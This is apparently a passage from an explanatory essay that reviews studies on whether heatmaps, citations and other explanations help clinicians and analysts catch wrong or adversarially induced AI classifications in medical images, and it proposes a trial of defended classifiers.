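|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29 | 30 | 94 | 85 |
| 2 (13) | 51 | 65 | 65 | 49 |
| 3 (12) | 35 | 51 | 100 | 97 |
| 4 (7) | 71 | 70 | 94 | 95 |
| 5 (under 1) | 44 | 27 | 61 | 65 |

Only reader 3 clearly benefited from the training, although Zhou and colleagues say it showed promise. Reader 2 spotted more fakes but rejected about half of the real images, and reader 5 got worse at spotting fakes. On average, readers spotted 49% of fakes after training, up from 46%, but recognised 78% of real images, down from 83%.

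The difference images are close to an ideal explanation of tampering, since they show exactly what changed. But the readers saw them only for the training examples. The experiment suggests that studying past attacks is not enough to detect new ones. It does not show whether a heatmap of the suspicious area would help readers with the image they are examining.

Even reader 4, who did best, would struggle in a hospital where tampering is rare. If 100 of 100,000 scans were altered, then at her first-test rates she would catch 71 and wrongly reject about 5,994 real ones.

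### Wrong advice about a genuine image

Zhou and colleagues expect experts to catch attacks that add only faint noise, because the anatomy still looks the same and doesn't match the network's wrong answer. But a radiologist will catch the error only if she trusts her own reading more than the software's.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives reason to doubt that clinicians will reliably catch errors. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The images were unaltered and of the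 kind these radiologists read at work. An error rate of 12 in 40 is high for a product on sale, but an attacker could cause one that high.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations reduce this kind of harm. They randomly assigned 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see a model's predictions with or without heatmaps. The participants read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Without the model, they were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed when they saw its predictions, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

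| Model | Predictions only | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

One of the biased models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The heatmaps showed this by highlighting irrelevant features such as the low bone density of elderly patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice this and stop relying on the model.

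The heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, and this gain was not statistically significant. Its confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so a moderate benefit is possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have left more than a third of the loss. The apparent benefit with the standard model was also small, at 1.5 points.

This is a serious problem for the idea that a faithful map protects users by looking absurd when the network relies on the wrong cue. The implausible map in the earlier example with 100 nodule marks was a useful warning, but such warnings work only if people heed them. Radiologists might do better than the participants in this study, who mostly treat patients and may know less about reading X-rays or heatmaps. The study was also an online survey with fairly young participants.

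Jabbour and colleagues found in an experiment that heatmaps failed to prevent the harm, but they did not find that heatmaps increased it. Singh and colleagues make a stronger claim, crediting Ghassemi's group with a "landmark study" in which saliency maps made physicians significantly more likely to accept wrong advice. The group's 2021 article on the false hope of explainable AI appears to be a viewpoint that reports no such experiment.

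### More trust, few tests of safety

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The table counts only studies that measured the outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
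| Decisions or diagnostic accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety, including resistance to wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first two rows provide little evidence about whether people catch errors, although the results look encouraging. In Aachen, for example, radiologists rated how well the maps pointed to a disease. Most of the reviewed studies were also small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias.

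The second row also combines cases where the software was right with cases where it was wrong. Some of these studies compared clinicians working alone with clinicians who had both a prediction and an explanation, so any improvement might come entirely from the prediction. One trial measured the two effects separately. In it, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans and were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the software's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes of mind that the maps prompted were wrong.

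Two studies outside the review's main count had similar results. In one, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms, and neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical scores reduced over-reliance, even though the researchers had designed those explanations by hand. In the other, an eye-tracking study, physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe. An explanation is less likely to alert people to an unusual error if they look at it no more closely than usual.

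Ud Din and colleagues report that clinicians in a small study complied with 86% of predictions "even on deliberately misclassified cases". The study, *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, gives 86% as an average and says that its 10 clinicians relied too much on the software even when it was wrong. If that average includes correct predictions, it is a much weaker measure of how often the clinicians accepted wrong ones. The misclassified cases also seem to have been harder. More experienced clinicians complied more in this study, whereas experience gave some protection in Dratsch's.

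Users' confidence is a poor substitute for measuring their errors. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, participants using a support system were right 62.5% of the time when it suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. They felt somewhat more confident with the system on (p = 0.058, just short of statistical significance), but their confidence did not track the system's accuracy. Lago and colleagues sensibly include the effect on users' performance among their criteria for evaluating explanations, but their test on synthetic mammograms did not measure it.

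### How the same explanation can help and harm

An explanation that makes people follow advice more often will help when the advice is usually right and harm when it is usually wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) shows both effects in 46 physicians. With help from a language model, their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But citations had two opposite effects:

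- When the physician was wrong and the model was right, she adopted its answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one.
- When the physician was right and the model was wrong, she kept her own answer 92% of the time without a supporting citation and 35% of the time with one.

The physicians do not seem to have received citations at random, so differences between the questions may explain some of the gap. Taken at face value, the figures imply that citations help only if the model is right in more than 57 of every 100 disagreements in which either it or the physician is right. If the model is right in 80, citations raise the number of correct final answers from 80 × 0.34 + 20 × 0.92 ≈ 46 to 80 × 0.77 + 20 × 0.35 ≈ 69. If the model is right in only 20, citations lower the number from about 80 to 43.

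An attacker who fools a classifier makes it wrong in more of its disagreements with clinicians. An explanation that improved results in every ordinary trial could therefore make an attack more damaging, even if the attacker never touched the explanation. An effective defence reduces this danger by keeping the software right in most disagreements. Radiologists may treat citations differently from heatmaps, but the same arithmetic applies to any explanation that makes people more willing to agree with the software.

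Combined scores can hide this pattern. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measures "appropriate reliance", which counts both following right advice and overriding wrong advice. Adding explanations in ordinary language raised this score by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 with another. Yet people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against treating the gain as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

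The same caution applies to a more favourable result in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies. In one study, researchers varied whether the advice was correct, and clinicians performed better overall with explanations. The score again combined agreeing with correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, so it doesn't show which improved.

### Where explanations did help

The two positive safety results in Ud Din and colleagues' review both came from designs that made clinicians compare alternatives. One design, called "judicial", presented evidence for and against a diagnosis. Ten clinicians diagnosed more accurately with it, and their trust better matched the software's reliability. The other showed 16 clinicians similar past cases instead of a heatmap, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Ud Din and colleagues think such designs work because people have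 to weigh the alternatives. This is plausible, but the samples were small and the second gain was only about two percentage points.

According to *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations help more when they show where and why the software might fail than when they describe its reasoning in general. For the hip patient's X-ray, such an explanation could be a message that the software often misses nodules behind the ribs. The paper also cites evidence that people over-rely on software less if they have to engage with an explanation before deciding. Asking the radiologist to mark any suspicious spot before the software shows its answer would use a similar idea.

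Examples also have some support outside medicine. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes experiments in which people without special expertise classified tables of data and short texts. Of the kinds of explanation tested, including saliency scores, only examples improved their overall performance. The review by Ud Din and colleagues gives much weight to a trial in which 118 people who were not medical experts preferred counterfactual images to two kinds of heatmap. But the reported advantages concern understanding, trust and satisfaction, which are not the same as catching errors.

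*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a radiography study in which radiologists became more accurate, and more receptive to the software's advice, with explanations of features in the particular image than with general prototypes. They were mostly unaware of the influence. This finding is a reason not to simply tell manufacturers to replace heatmaps with examples. A past case that closely matches the patient may prompt a useful comparison, but a typical example of the disease may add little.

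The same paper reports a study in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. This supports giving explanations to less experienced clinicians, though Dratsch's results show that they may also be the most easily misled.

Results from routine care are mixed too. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 45 emergency physicians who received predictions with heatmaps while reading chest X-rays did not change their diagnoses. A different system, which explained its grading of narrowed neck arteries during the scan, improved diagnosis at three hospitals. As with the smaller trials, a manufacturer would have to show how much of that improvement came from the explanation.

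### Twelve seconds and a second opinion

None of these experiments appears to have tested soldiers or military image analysts, so whether their results apply to the captain depends on how similar her task is to the ones studied. Like a radiologist, she looks at an image and decides whether to accept a label. But she has seconds to decide, and she may never learn whether she was right. The review of 57 studies lists time pressure among the conditions that can encourage over-reliance.

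Explanations can also slow people down. Lago and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took 140% longer to answer questions when shown a detailed graph of the image regions behind a label. At that rate, the captain's twelve seconds would become about 29. Ordinary heatmaps added no time, but that kind of explanation failed to protect clinicians from the biased model. Making the graph interactive cut response times by 30% and raised accuracy by 30%, so the display's design matters as well as its content.

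The "judicial" approach might suit the captain best if she has half a minute. Her screen could show that the parallel tubes suggest a launcher while the flat trailer and nearby irrigation channel suggest a lorry, instead of showing "rocket launcher, 0.93" and a heatmap over the pipes. She would then have a specific reason to ask for another view. But if an enemy had fooled the network, the evidence on both sides could be misleading because it would come from that same network. A human analyst or another sensor would be a safer source for the opposing case.

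### The missing trial of a defended classifier

In a few studies, people evaluated explanations from defended systems. Radiologists in Aachen rated maps from adversarially trained networks, Bhusal's group asked students whether similar maps made them trust a label, and two annotators judged the written reasons from *ExplainableGuard*. These studies measured plausibility, clarity or trust, but not whether people overrode wrong labels more often when they saw an explanation.

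A defence could make errors harder to catch by making them rarer under attack, so that a radiologist may see hundreds of correct labels before a wrong one. In Dratsch's experiment, ten correct suggestions were meant to establish the system's credibility, and many radiologists then followed the wrong ones. A rare error may be especially hard to catch if it comes with one of the cleaner maps that won the students' trust. But if errors become rare enough, patients could still be better off even though radiologists catch a smaller share of them.

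A trial could settle whether explanations help radiologists catch errors. Researchers would give radiologists labels from an ordinary and a defended network, with and without explanation maps, for both genuine images and attacked images that got past the defence. The researchers would report separately how many correct labels the radiologists accepted and how many wrong ones they overrode.

The trial should also include abstentions, which none of these experiments seems to have tested. Some radiologists would see "image not analysed" and others "this image may have been altered", and the researchers would record how often each group asked for a new X-ray. They would need to include many false alarms, because a message that makes radiologists repeat every flagged X-ray would catch the tampered ones but would also expose thousands of patients to unnecessary radiation.
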